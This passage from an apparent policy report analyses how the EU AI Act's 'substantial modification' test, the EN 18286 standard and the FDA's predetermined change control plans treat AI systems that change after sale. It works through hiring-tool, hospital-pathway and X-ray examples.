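| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | Quality checks on data used for further training |

EN 18286 appears to be the only one of these standards in place in early December 2026. CEN and CENELEC published it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The European Parliament's researchers described all the others as still in development that month. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but the risk management draft alone had received over 400 requests for reconsideration by the spring.

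The public has had little opportunity to see most of these drafts because working drafts are confidential. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies prepare them. The secrecy matters more than it would for ordinary technical documents because a cited standard shapes how companies comply with the law.

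General-purpose AI models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission refers providers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. If the hiring company's supplier updates its language model, neither company has a harmonised standard for assessing the updated model itself.

### What EN 18286 requires when a system changes

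EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its business and sets no performance level for the AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the life cycle, intended mainly to help providers comply with Article 17 of the Act. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including procedures for managing modifications.

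CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes the October 2025 draft of the standard, on which national members commented before the final vote. The published wording may differ in places. The draft requires the provider to document its processes, maintain them throughout the life cycle, and regularly review which legal requirements apply. Separate clauses cover changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements.

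The draft also repeats the Act's definition of a substantial modification almost word for word. For each change, the hiring company would first have to check whether it had foreseen and planned the change in the original conformity assessment. If not, it would have to check whether the change affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. A nightly adjustment within limits that the company described and assessed beforehand is therefore less likely to count as a substantial modification than an unexpected adjustment, even a smaller one.

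Record-keeping could be a heavy burden for systems that update often. The draft defines traceability as the ability to trace a system's history, including how the provider developed, validated, operated and monitored it. A high-risk product updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer is, would have about 1,750 versions a year. A provider could keep these records automatically, but people could not review every version in depth.

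Good procedures do not show that a learning system still works well. Article 15 of the Act, for example, requires providers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. If the hiring tool ranks certain applicants at the top, recruiters may interview more of them because they see them first. Training the tool on those interviews would then reinforce its original ranking. EN 18286 can require the company to have a process for handling this problem, but technical methods for measuring it belong in the unfinished standards on accuracy and bias.

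### Two meanings of autonomy

EN 18286 takes its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, which follows the OECD's approach. It takes "inference", "training", "prediction" and "machine learning model" from ISO/IEC 22989. It changes the Act's "may exhibit adaptiveness" to "can exhibit adaptiveness" and adds a note that not all AI systems have this ability, in line with the Commission's guidelines.

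The terms borrowed from ISO also matter to the dispute over whether simple statistical tools count as AI. To explain machine learning, the draft uses ISO's example of linear regression, in which a computer fits a straight line to data and produces a formula such as *y* = 3 + 7*x*. The Commission's guidelines can be read as excluding such methods from the definition of AI. A standard cannot change the scope of the Act, but a provider who argued that a fitted formula is not AI would have to explain why a standard written for the Act presents one as a machine-learning model.

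"Autonomy" is likely to cause more trouble. In the Act, it means a degree of independence from human involvement. ISO/IEC 22989 calls that automation and reserves "autonomy" for the level above full automation. The draft EN 18286 uses the word in its definition of an AI system without explaining it, and refers readers to the ISO and IEC terminology databases for further terms. An engineer who looked the word up there could easily apply the wrong meaning.

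Suppose the hiring company adds a feature that rejects applicants and emails them without asking a recruiter. Under the Act, the tool has become much more autonomous. Under ISO/IEC 22989, it has become more automated but still has no autonomy, because the company sets its goal. The Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. If the engineers write "no autonomy" in the risk assessment and a reviewer reads that in the Act's sense, the company may provide too little oversight.

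A similar misunderstanding could arise over learning. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft risk management standard requires providers to consider both the autonomy and the adaptiveness of a system's behaviour during operation. An engineer who equated adaptiveness with ISO's continuous learning would report no adaptiveness for a tool with frozen weights, even if its stored notes had been changing its rankings for months. The company could avoid both mistakes by describing what the tool does without human approval and what it retains from use, instead of relying on the terms "autonomy" and "adaptiveness".

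## When does EU law treat a changed system as a new one?

The AI Act treats a high-risk AI system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new conformity assessment. Whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on what the provider planned and documented before the first sale, so two companies could make the same update to similar products and have different duties.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to hiring tools, so authorities and courts have had no reason to apply the test to one. Lawyers can rely only on the text and commentary.

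### The test step by step

The draft EN 18286 repeats the definition in Article 3(23) of the Act, which covers unplanned changes that alter a system's intended purpose or affect its compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness among these requirements.

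A provider could apply the definition in this order:

1. Check that the system is high-risk and already on the market or in use. If it is not high-risk, check whether the change gives it a high-risk purpose, which would bring it under these requirements for the first time.
2. Check whether the initial assessment covered the change. If so, and the system stays within the limits set there, the old assessment still holds.
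3. If the assessment did not cover the change, check whether it affects compliance with any high-risk requirement.
4. Check also whether it alters the intended purpose.
5. If it does either, carry out a new conformity assessment. Otherwise, update the records and continue.

The wording leaves some doubt about step 3. Article 3(23) applies if compliance "is affected", but recital 128 calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance. Under the article, a company could test the new version and skip the reassessment if nothing relevant had changed. Under the recital, a possible effect on compliance might be enough to require reassessment. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the company that tests first has the better argument.

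Schnurr points to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules, under which a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. The makers of hiring tools carry out the assessment themselves, because among the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside body. The maker therefore decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed product complies. National authorities can check both decisions, but usually only afterwards.

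### Planned changes to systems that learn

Article 43(4) contains an exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV(2)(f) requires that documentation to describe in detail the predetermined changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

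Nobody can list the weights a learning system will have next year, so a useful plan has to describe how the weights may change and which results must stay within limits. The company behind a hiring tool that learns every night, for example, might commit to training it only on recruiters' decisions from the past 90 days. Each new version would have to rank a fixed set of 5,000 old applications with at least 85% accuracy, and shortlist every demographic group at no less than 90% of the rate for any other. If a version failed, the tool would return to the previous one and alert an engineer. The Act prescribes none of these numbers, so the company would have to justify them.

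The exemption overlaps with the definition, which already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The overlap matters for a company that retrains its model by hand once a year. Recital 128 describes continued learning as automatic adaptation, so this company may be unable to use the exemption, but it can still argue that it planned the retraining. Read literally, the definition would even require less of this company than the exemption requires of one whose tool learns by itself, because only the exemption expressly requires a description in the technical documentation. Under a better reading, both companies would have to provide similar detail, since Annex IV(2)(f) is not limited to learning systems and a provider cannot have assessed a change that it only mentioned.

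The duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4) applies even when the provider has planned a change. Providers of systems that continue to learn must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. For example, if a hiring tool learns from interviews that its own rankings led to, the provider could show recruiters some applications in random order and give those decisions more weight in training. If a loop still skewed the rankings and pushed them outside the planned limits, the tool could undergo a substantial modification without anyone releasing an update.

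### Five changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a similar tool, which the vendor has assessed for ranking candidates against a fixed competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later also uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate it. He then describes four smaller changes without settling how the test applies to them. The table gives the most likely result for each.

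| Change | Did the initial assessment cover it? | Effect | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for promotions, with staff data and video analysis | Only if the vendor assessed this use too | New purpose, new data and new functions | Substantial |
| Use for all job roles | No, only entry-level retail jobs | Wider purpose, with roles nobody has tested | Probably substantial |
| Retraining on the latest twelve months of applications | Yes, if the vendor described it and set limits | Performance may shift slightly between demographic groups | Not substantial within the limits |
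| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off | Yes, if the vendor tested that range of settings | Different people reach the shortlist | Not substantial within the tested range |
| Replacement of the underlying language model | Rarely in enough detail | Accuracy changes significantly | Probably substantial |

A change from recruitment to promotion decisions is the easiest case because Annex III lists them as separate uses. Schnurr argues that a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification, but that an expansion within a single use is more ambiguous.

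Extending the tool to all job roles is such an expansion because of how the vendor described its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the legal definition of intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" given in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This vendor specified entry-level retail jobs, so ranking accountants is outside the purpose it assessed. If its brochure had offered the tool for every vacancy, the intended purpose would have been wider from the start, but the vendor would also have needed evidence that the tool worked for accountants.

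Changing a setting, such as the cut-off score or the scoring weights, can matter as much as new code. Suppose 30% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones reach the shortlist, and a lower cut-off raises these shares to 50% and 45%. Older applicants now reach the shortlist at 90% of the younger group's rate, up from 67%. Different scoring weights could just as easily widen the gap. A change that only improves the system is probably not a substantial modification. The word "affected" in Article 3(23) could cover improvements because it does not specify a direction, but the Blue Guide's test requires a new type of hazard or a higher level of risk, and recital 128 ties the Act to that older approach. Few updates improve everything, however, and the lower cut-off also gives recruiters more weak applications.

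The vendor built the settings page, so it must have expected customers to use it, but that doesn't mean it tested every possible setting. The safest design would block any setting outside the range the vendor has tested.

Replacing the language model raises the same problem on a larger scale. A vendor can foresee that its supplier will release a new model but not how that model will score applicants. Schnurr leaves open whether a sufficiently broad initial assessment could cover the replacement. If the new model passed all the original tests with similar results, the vendor could reasonably argue that compliance was unaffected. That argument is weak in Schnurr's example because accuracy changes significantly. The retailer could also take over the provider's duties if its own changes amount to a substantial modification.

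It can also be unclear when a modification takes place. Software companies often try an update on a random share of users before they release it to everyone. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that if the vendor ran an updated version on 5% of real applicants, a regulator could see this as either research on the next version or deployment of a modified system. Deployment is the more natural description when the results decide who gets an interview, because the test affects those applicants in the same way a full release would. The Act's rules for testing high-risk systems on real people require a testing plan, registration and informed consent, but they were written for products not yet on the market.

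### How broadly can a provider describe its plans?

Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how much the initial assessment covers. A narrow assessment is cheaper at first but makes later reassessments more likely, while a broad one postpones them, perhaps indefinitely. For example, a provider might write that it "may update the model to maintain or improve performance", which would cover almost any change.

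Such a sentence should not be enough, because Annex IV(2)(f) requires a detailed description, and a provider cannot show how it will keep a system compliant through changes it has not identified. But the Act sets no minimum level of detail and no limit on how much performance may change. US medical device regulators approve comparable plans themselves, but no outside body reads a hiring tool's plan before sale, so an authority might first see it after a rejected applicant complains.

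If authorities do enforce the requirements, a broader plan requires more evidence. For example, if a plan allows three scoring weights to take any of ten values each, the vendor needs evidence that the tool is accurate and fair across all 1,000 combinations, or a good reason for testing only a sample. A vague plan therefore appeals mainly to companies that do not expect anyone to ask for this evidence.

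The 2026 amendments could make vague plans harder to challenge. Small and medium-sized companies could already simplify the Annex IV information they provide, and the amendments extend this option to somewhat larger companies. The Commission has to design the form for the simplified information. If it leaves only a few lines for planned changes, an authority will find it difficult to fault a company for giving little detail.

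There is a good case for having an exemption. Without one, a provider whose tool learned every night might need 365 assessments a year and would probably switch the learning off. Providers would also have a reason not to fix known faults. Bosch's maintenance models, for example, would have become less useful. Schnurr warns against reading "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their systems, and argues that routine changes should generally not count, since providers must monitor their products anyway. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although it attributes the views to the author alone.

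The argument is strongest for retraining that corrects a decline in performance, because delay would leave people with a worse system. It is weaker for a new language model or a video feature, which the vendor can test for several weeks while customers keep using the old version. The high-risk requirements still apply in both cases, so an update that made the hiring tool discriminate would breach them even if it were exempt from a new assessment.

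### Change without a clear moment

The hiring formula described earlier, which a program refits every night, shows why gradual change is difficult to regulate. Suppose the weight on experience falls by 0.001 a night, from 0.3 to 0.1 over 200 nights. For an applicant with five years of experience and a test score of 60, the formula reduces to *z* = 5*w* − 1, where *w* is the weight on experience. The tool recommends an interview as long as *z* is above zero, so *w* must be above 0.2. The recommendation therefore changes to a rejection on the hundredth night.

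The version of the hundredth night is almost the same as the previous night's, but its weight on experience is a third lower than in the version the company assessed. Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, which favours comparison with the assessed version. However, it also uses the words "a change" and does not specify whether a hundred small adjustments add up to one. A good plan would avoid this problem. For example, if the company had committed to keeping the weight above 0.2, the tool would have left its planned limits on the hundredth night.

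The Blue Guide offers limited help because its authors had more distinct events in mind. In Schnurr's summary, a modified product counts as new under three conditions:

- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

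The guide has a parallel test for software, and allows manufacturers to treat updates that do not affect compliance as maintenance. The condition about making the product available works for a rebuilt machine or a downloaded update, but fits poorly with a tool that keeps learning on an employer's server, since nobody supplies anything new. Article 43(4) of the AI Act partly solves this problem by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current deployer. But it does not specify when the provider has to check whether such a modification has occurred.

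Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether a series of small updates has become substantial in total. If the company reviewed the hiring formula every 90 nights, it would find a weight of 0.21 the first time and 0.12 the second, and so detect the crossing 80 nights late. Reviewing every 30 nights would cut the delay to 20 nights but require three times as many reviews. Schnurr acknowledges that regulators would have to weigh the benefit against this burden. An automatic check every night would be even less work for a formula with three numbers, but it is less clear what to check in a language model with billions of them, or in an agent that accumulates memories.

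A system's performance can decline without a substantial modification, because Article 3(23) requires a change to the system. If applicants start writing their applications with chatbots, for example, the hiring tool may become less accurate although nobody has changed it. In Ferrario's hospital triage example, the outbreak altered the mix of patients before the provider retrained the system, but only the retraining raised the question of reassessment. A provider could avoid that question by leaving a declining system alone. The Act addresses this through the provider's duties to monitor the system and keep it compliant. Those duties need to work well because the modification test gives providers no incentive to make repairs.

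### Ferrario's criterion for sameness

Ferrario suggests a more explicit comparison for the triage system, adapted from Carrara and Vermaas's work on the identity of artefacts. On this comparison, a system stays the same only if its function, its provider's documented commitments (the "trustworthiness profile") and its success in meeting them (the "trustworthiness level") are all unchanged. The trustworthiness level is a single score for a given time.

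These concepts match the stages of the AI Act fairly closely. The conformity assessment fixes the function and the profile, monitoring after sale tracks the level, and a substantial modification marks the end of the old system. The account explains why a system can remain the same system after every weight is replaced, and why an unchanged model may count as a different system once someone uses it for another job. It also helps with gradual change, because a provider can compare the system on any two dates, including today and the day of the original assessment.

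Taken literally, the criterion is too strict. If the levels must be equal, a small improvement in accuracy makes the system a new one. Regulators would have to allow some tolerance and would then face the same argument about thresholds as before.

The single score can also hide changes that matter. Suppose a provider averages an accuracy score of 90 and a fairness score of 80, which gives 85. After an update, the scores are 96 and 74, which still average 85. The function, the profile and the level are all unchanged, so the criterion would treat the two versions as the same system. Under the AI Act, a system has to meet each requirement, so better accuracy could not make up for fairness that had fallen below what the requirements allow. Ferrario's practical recommendations, which do not depend on the score, are that providers describe intended purposes precisely enough to be tested, and that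 they report on trustworthiness in a standard form so that others can compare versions.

### When connected systems change together

A hospital can face a failure that none of its suppliers caused by breaking the rules. Schnurr describes four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately, that pass information along a surgical pathway:

| System | What it does | What it receives from another system |
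|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before surgery | Estimates the risk of death within 30 days and of major complications | Nothing |
| Anaesthesia advice | Suggests doses during the operation | The patient's risk rating |
| Early warning on the ward | Raises an alarm when vital signs deteriorate | The patient's risk class, which sets how sensitive the alarm is |
| Bed management | Supports decisions on intensive care, ward beds and discharge | The probability of deterioration |

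The vendor of the risk assessment recalibrates its model on a larger, more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. Yet the ward system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

The reason is that the ward system chooses its alarm setting by risk class. Suppose the hospital counts patients as high-risk if their estimated risk of death is above 5%, and the update lowers the estimate for an 80-year-old from 6% to 4%. The ward system then moves this patient to its less sensitive setting for low-risk patients. Its developers tested that setting on the people whom the old risk model called low-risk, who may have been younger on average and deteriorated differently. The alarm could therefore come too late even if the new estimate is correct.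 The bed management system would also receive a misleading probability and might recommend discharge.

Article 3(23) concerns a change to an AI system, but the ward system is unchanged and has only received a different input. There is also no initial assessment of the whole pathway to compare with the new situation. Schnurr notes that it is unclear where the modification would be located and how the vendors and the hospital should share responsibility.

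Each vendor could reduce the risk by stating which inputs it has tested, including the version of any system that supplies them. The hospital would then know to check the ward system after an update to the risk assessment. The Act's rules on cooperation between suppliers and on monitoring could support this, but they do not specify it. Treating the whole pathway as one system would be more thorough, but a minor update by one vendor could then require the hospital to arrange tests of products from three others.

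### Systems already on the market

The Digital Omnibus changed the dates and the treatment of older products. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication in the Official Journal. It did not change the definition of substantial modification, the exemption for predetermined changes, the duty on feedback loops or Annex IV(2)(f).

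| Type of high-risk system | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 111, the Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give the cut-off for older systems as 2 August 2026, but the July amendments replaced that date.

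The grace period also covers units sold after the deadline if at least one unit of the same "type and model" was lawfully sold before it, according to recital 39 of the amending regulation. If the software company sold the first copy of its hiring tool in November 2027, it could keep selling the same product to private employers in 2032 without a conformity assessment under the Act. A competitor that first sold an identical product in January 2028 would need one.

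The Act uses "significant changes in their designs" here instead of "substantial modification". Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance. The definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to older systems, though, because it depends on what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, and many of these systems have never had one. An authority would need another baseline, such as the design documents from the time of the first sale.

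Continued learning makes this harder to decide. If the hiring tool already adjusted its weights every night in November 2027, the company can argue that learning is part of the design and that new weights don't change it. Then the tool could become very different from its first version without ever coming under the high-risk requirements. An authority could reply that the equivalence with substantial modification makes performance relevant too, and that the company had no assessed plan to rely on. The authority has the better argument once performance has clearly changed, but the recital's emphasis on design gives the company some support. Replacing the language model would be much more likely to end the grace period.

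Disputes may also arise over whether versions sold at the same time are the same "type and model". Ferrario argues that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two such versions are the same system. In his example, airport authorities buy two biometric identification systems from one vendor. The systems use the same open-source models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and has a different interface. The authorities regard them as the same product, while the vendor insists that the faster one is different and charges more for it. A vendor relying on the grace period would instead want to present its new version as the same type and model as the old one, perhaps while advertising it to customers as a major improvement.

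### The missing guidelines

The Commission must publish guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), but it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026. In June, Schnurr described them as forthcoming. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk. In them, the Commission mentions separate guidance in preparation on responsibilities along the supply chain.

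One tracker of EU documents lists a Commission communication of 5 November 2026, C(2026) 7702, without giving its subject. It is probably unrelated to substantial modification. On the same day, the Commission updated its page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which it first published in July and which are now available in the EU's other languages. The matching date suggests that the communication is the formal version of those guidelines, although the page does not give the document's number.

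Schnurr proposes that the guidelines on substantial modification combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. The guidelines could distinguish changes to the model, the surrounding system, safeguards such as output filters, and human supervision. The Commission already has a template in its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification very similarly. There, the Commission goes through examples of software updates and considers whether each one creates new ways to attack a product or makes known risks more likely or more serious.

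Numerical thresholds would make it easier to predict whether a changed system counts as new, but a fixed limit on changes in accuracy might suit a hiring tool and be far too loose for an anaesthesia system. Examples for each sector would take longer to write. Vendors of hiring tools need these examples well before December 2027, because they have to describe their planned changes in the initial assessment, and adding a change later raises the question of whether it was planned.

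## How do medical device regulators approve changes in advance?

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for longer than most authorities, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed method. When a manufacturer submits a device, it can include a list of future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA accepts this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer can make those changes later without asking again. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the maker of a hiring tool can rely on a plan that only it has assessed.

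### Locked and adaptive algorithms

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer releases a new version. An adaptive algorithm changes through use.

US device law was written for stable products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires another submission. This requirement made continuous learning impractical, so manufacturers submitted locked software, which does not learn from use, and the FDA cleared it.

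In *Science* in 2019, Babic, Gerke and colleagues described an "update problem" for regulators. Patients miss out on later improvements if a regulator authorises only the version it tested, but the test results may soon be out of date if it authorises a version that keeps learning. They argued that regulators should prioritise continuous monitoring over planning for future changes. The FDA had proposed change control plans earlier that year and has mostly followed the planning approach since.

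### Section 515C

Congress gave the plans a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *§ 360e–4*). Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

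The section covers all kinds of devices, so a manufacturer does not have to show that its software counts as AI. The manufacturer must still show that the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so it can't get an unsafe or ineffective product onto the market by promising to improve it later.

Under another provision, a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance may compare its product only with the version of a device that the FDA originally authorised, not with versions changed under the plan. Otherwise the competitor could rely on a version that no regulator had examined.

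### The three parts of a plan

The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it because the same agency decides on their applications. In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

| Part | What the manufacturer sets out |
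|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or a person will implement it, and whether it will reach all devices or only some |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria, and release the update |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect |

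The FDA recommends that manufacturers seek advance approval for a limited number of specific changes that they can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, supporting another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients for whom there was previously little data.

To catch gradual change, the FDA expects manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version.

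The FDA treats an authorised plan as one of the device's technological characteristics, like its sensors or its software design. A device that changes according to its plan is therefore still the device the FDA authorised. This approach is clearer than the AI Act about whether a changed system is still the same system, but it works only for changes that somebody anticipated.

### What a plan cannot cover

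Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. They should generally also keep it within its "indications for use", which describe the condition and patients the device is for, because the FDA finds it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would be safe for a different group. Narrow exceptions include naming another device that the software can work with.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show how strictly it applies these limits. In one, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and the manufacturer retrains it on the same images to detect collapsed lungs as well. Although the new function is as accurate as the old one, the manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan did not include collapsed lungs. In another, a retrained patient monitor can predict a crisis before it begins, while the old version could only detect one that had started. The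 manufacturer cannot advertise this ability without going back to the FDA, because nobody had specified how to test predictions.

Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too. A manufacturer could otherwise get a strict plan authorised and then loosen it.

### When an update fails

If an update misses its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan. It may always abandon a planned change.

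If a manufacturer releases an update without following the plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. This applies even if the updated device performs well. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for a group of patients included in the plan, but has to use a different method of establishing the correct answers. The manufacturer needs a new submission because it did not test the change in the agreed way.

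### An example with an image reader

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's queue. Its sensitivity is the share of collapsed lungs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other X-rays that it does not flag. The company plans to retrain the model every six months. It keeps 900 X-rays, 400 of which show a collapsed lung, away from the developers for testing.

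The plan sets two conditions for releasing an update:

- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 88%.
- Specificity may be no more than 1.5 percentage points below the version in use and no more than 2 points below the original.

The interval allows for chance in the choice of test images. For a measured sensitivity *s* on *n* X-rays that show a collapsed lung, the interval's lower end is approximately *s* − 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). The original version detects the collapsed lung in 368 of the 400 X-rays, so *s* is 92% and the lower end is 89.3%.

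| Version | Sensitivity | Lower end of interval | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 89.3% | 90% | Authorised |
| First update | 93% | 90.5% | 89% | Released |
| Second update | 94% | 91.7% | 87.8% | Rejected |
| Third update | 90% | 87.1% | 90% | Rejected |

The second update finds the most collapsed lungs but is rejected. Its specificity is only 1.2 points below that of the version in use but 2.2 points below that of the original, which means 220 more false alarms than the original for every 10,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung. The third update fails even though its measured sensitivity is above 88%, because 400 images are too few to rule out a true value below the floor. Hospitals keep using the first update after each rejection.

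Whether a new version can be released depends on the size of the test as well as the floor. With only 100 collapsed lungs to test on, the original's 92% would have had a lower end of 86.7%, which is below the floor, so the company could not have released even an identical version.

The company could also undermine the test by testing too many versions of an update. Suppose a version that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of bias when they reuse test data. A good plan would limit the number of attempts and require the company to record them all.

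Testing only the retraining method and then trusting every model it produces would be risky. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, repeatedly trained language models to detect false answers. For one combination of model and training set, about one run in five fell below the required performance, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. An image-reading model may be more or less stable, but the finding supports the FDA's approach of testing each new version.

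### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. Under its plan, the company added a second neural network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and kept the old model for patients whose lung capacity is unknown.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. Only 83 of the patients had the disease, so the rise in sensitivity amounts to three more correct diagnoses and could easily be due to chance.

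To pass, the update had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the company had to show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version on either measure. It passed comfortably, but a version that missed a few more patients than the old one could also have passed. The study, whose authors include IMVARIA staff, is good evidence that the update did no serious harm but weak evidence that it helped.

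### How many devices have plans?

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026. Few of them have predetermined change control plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them (5.4%).

Other researchers found different numbers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Together, these counts give at least 50 devices for 2024 and 2025 alone, more than Dabek and colleagues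 found over three years. The FDA's records may partly explain the differences, since its database and its summaries of individual devices did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. Plans are still uncommon by any of these counts.

In radiology, most planned changes involve retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. Outside radiology, Apple planned changes to the Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms. According to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, Apple's plan defined a "region of potential changes" to the feature's algorithms and a protocol for testing them.

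No public evidence shows that the FDA has authorised a device that learns continuously without a person releasing each update. When the FDA's guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were all locked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) still describes most of them as using fixed algorithms. The guidance does allow manufacturers to propose automatic updates, preferably within firm limits, and to adapt devices differently for each hospital. An exception could have escaped notice because public summaries often omit how updates are released, but the manufacturer would probably advertise such a notable first.

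### Other countries

In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published joint guiding principles for plans that describe planned changes to a device. Under the principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users, and it should cover the device's whole life. The principles are not binding, and a manufacturer still needs each country's regulator to accept its changes. Health Canada has since included such plans in its guidance on machine-learning devices, and the MHRA has included them in its programme to reform the rules on medical software.

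In the EU, manufacturers may have to assess the same update twice, once for whether it is a "significant" change under the Medical Device Regulation and once for whether it is a "substantial" modification under the AI Act. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in device law. A planned retraining could therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still need approval as a significant change to the device.

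Medical device law and the AI Act still overlap after the Digital Omnibus, because medical devices, unlike machinery, remain directly subject to the Act's requirements. The European Commission may limit particular requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary rules.

In December 2025 the Commission also proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the Medical Device Regulation. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome the plans but consider them only a partial solution. They report that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to freeze their models after release, even when patients and clinical practice are changing.

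### Are the plans too narrow?

Freyer and colleagues mainly object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that manufacturers of innovative products often can't foresee them. Such a plan can't cover a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new cases, or an agent that consults a medical database whose contents change every day. One author works for the device manufacturer Philips, which would benefit from more flexible rules, but the FDA's own examples support the objection.

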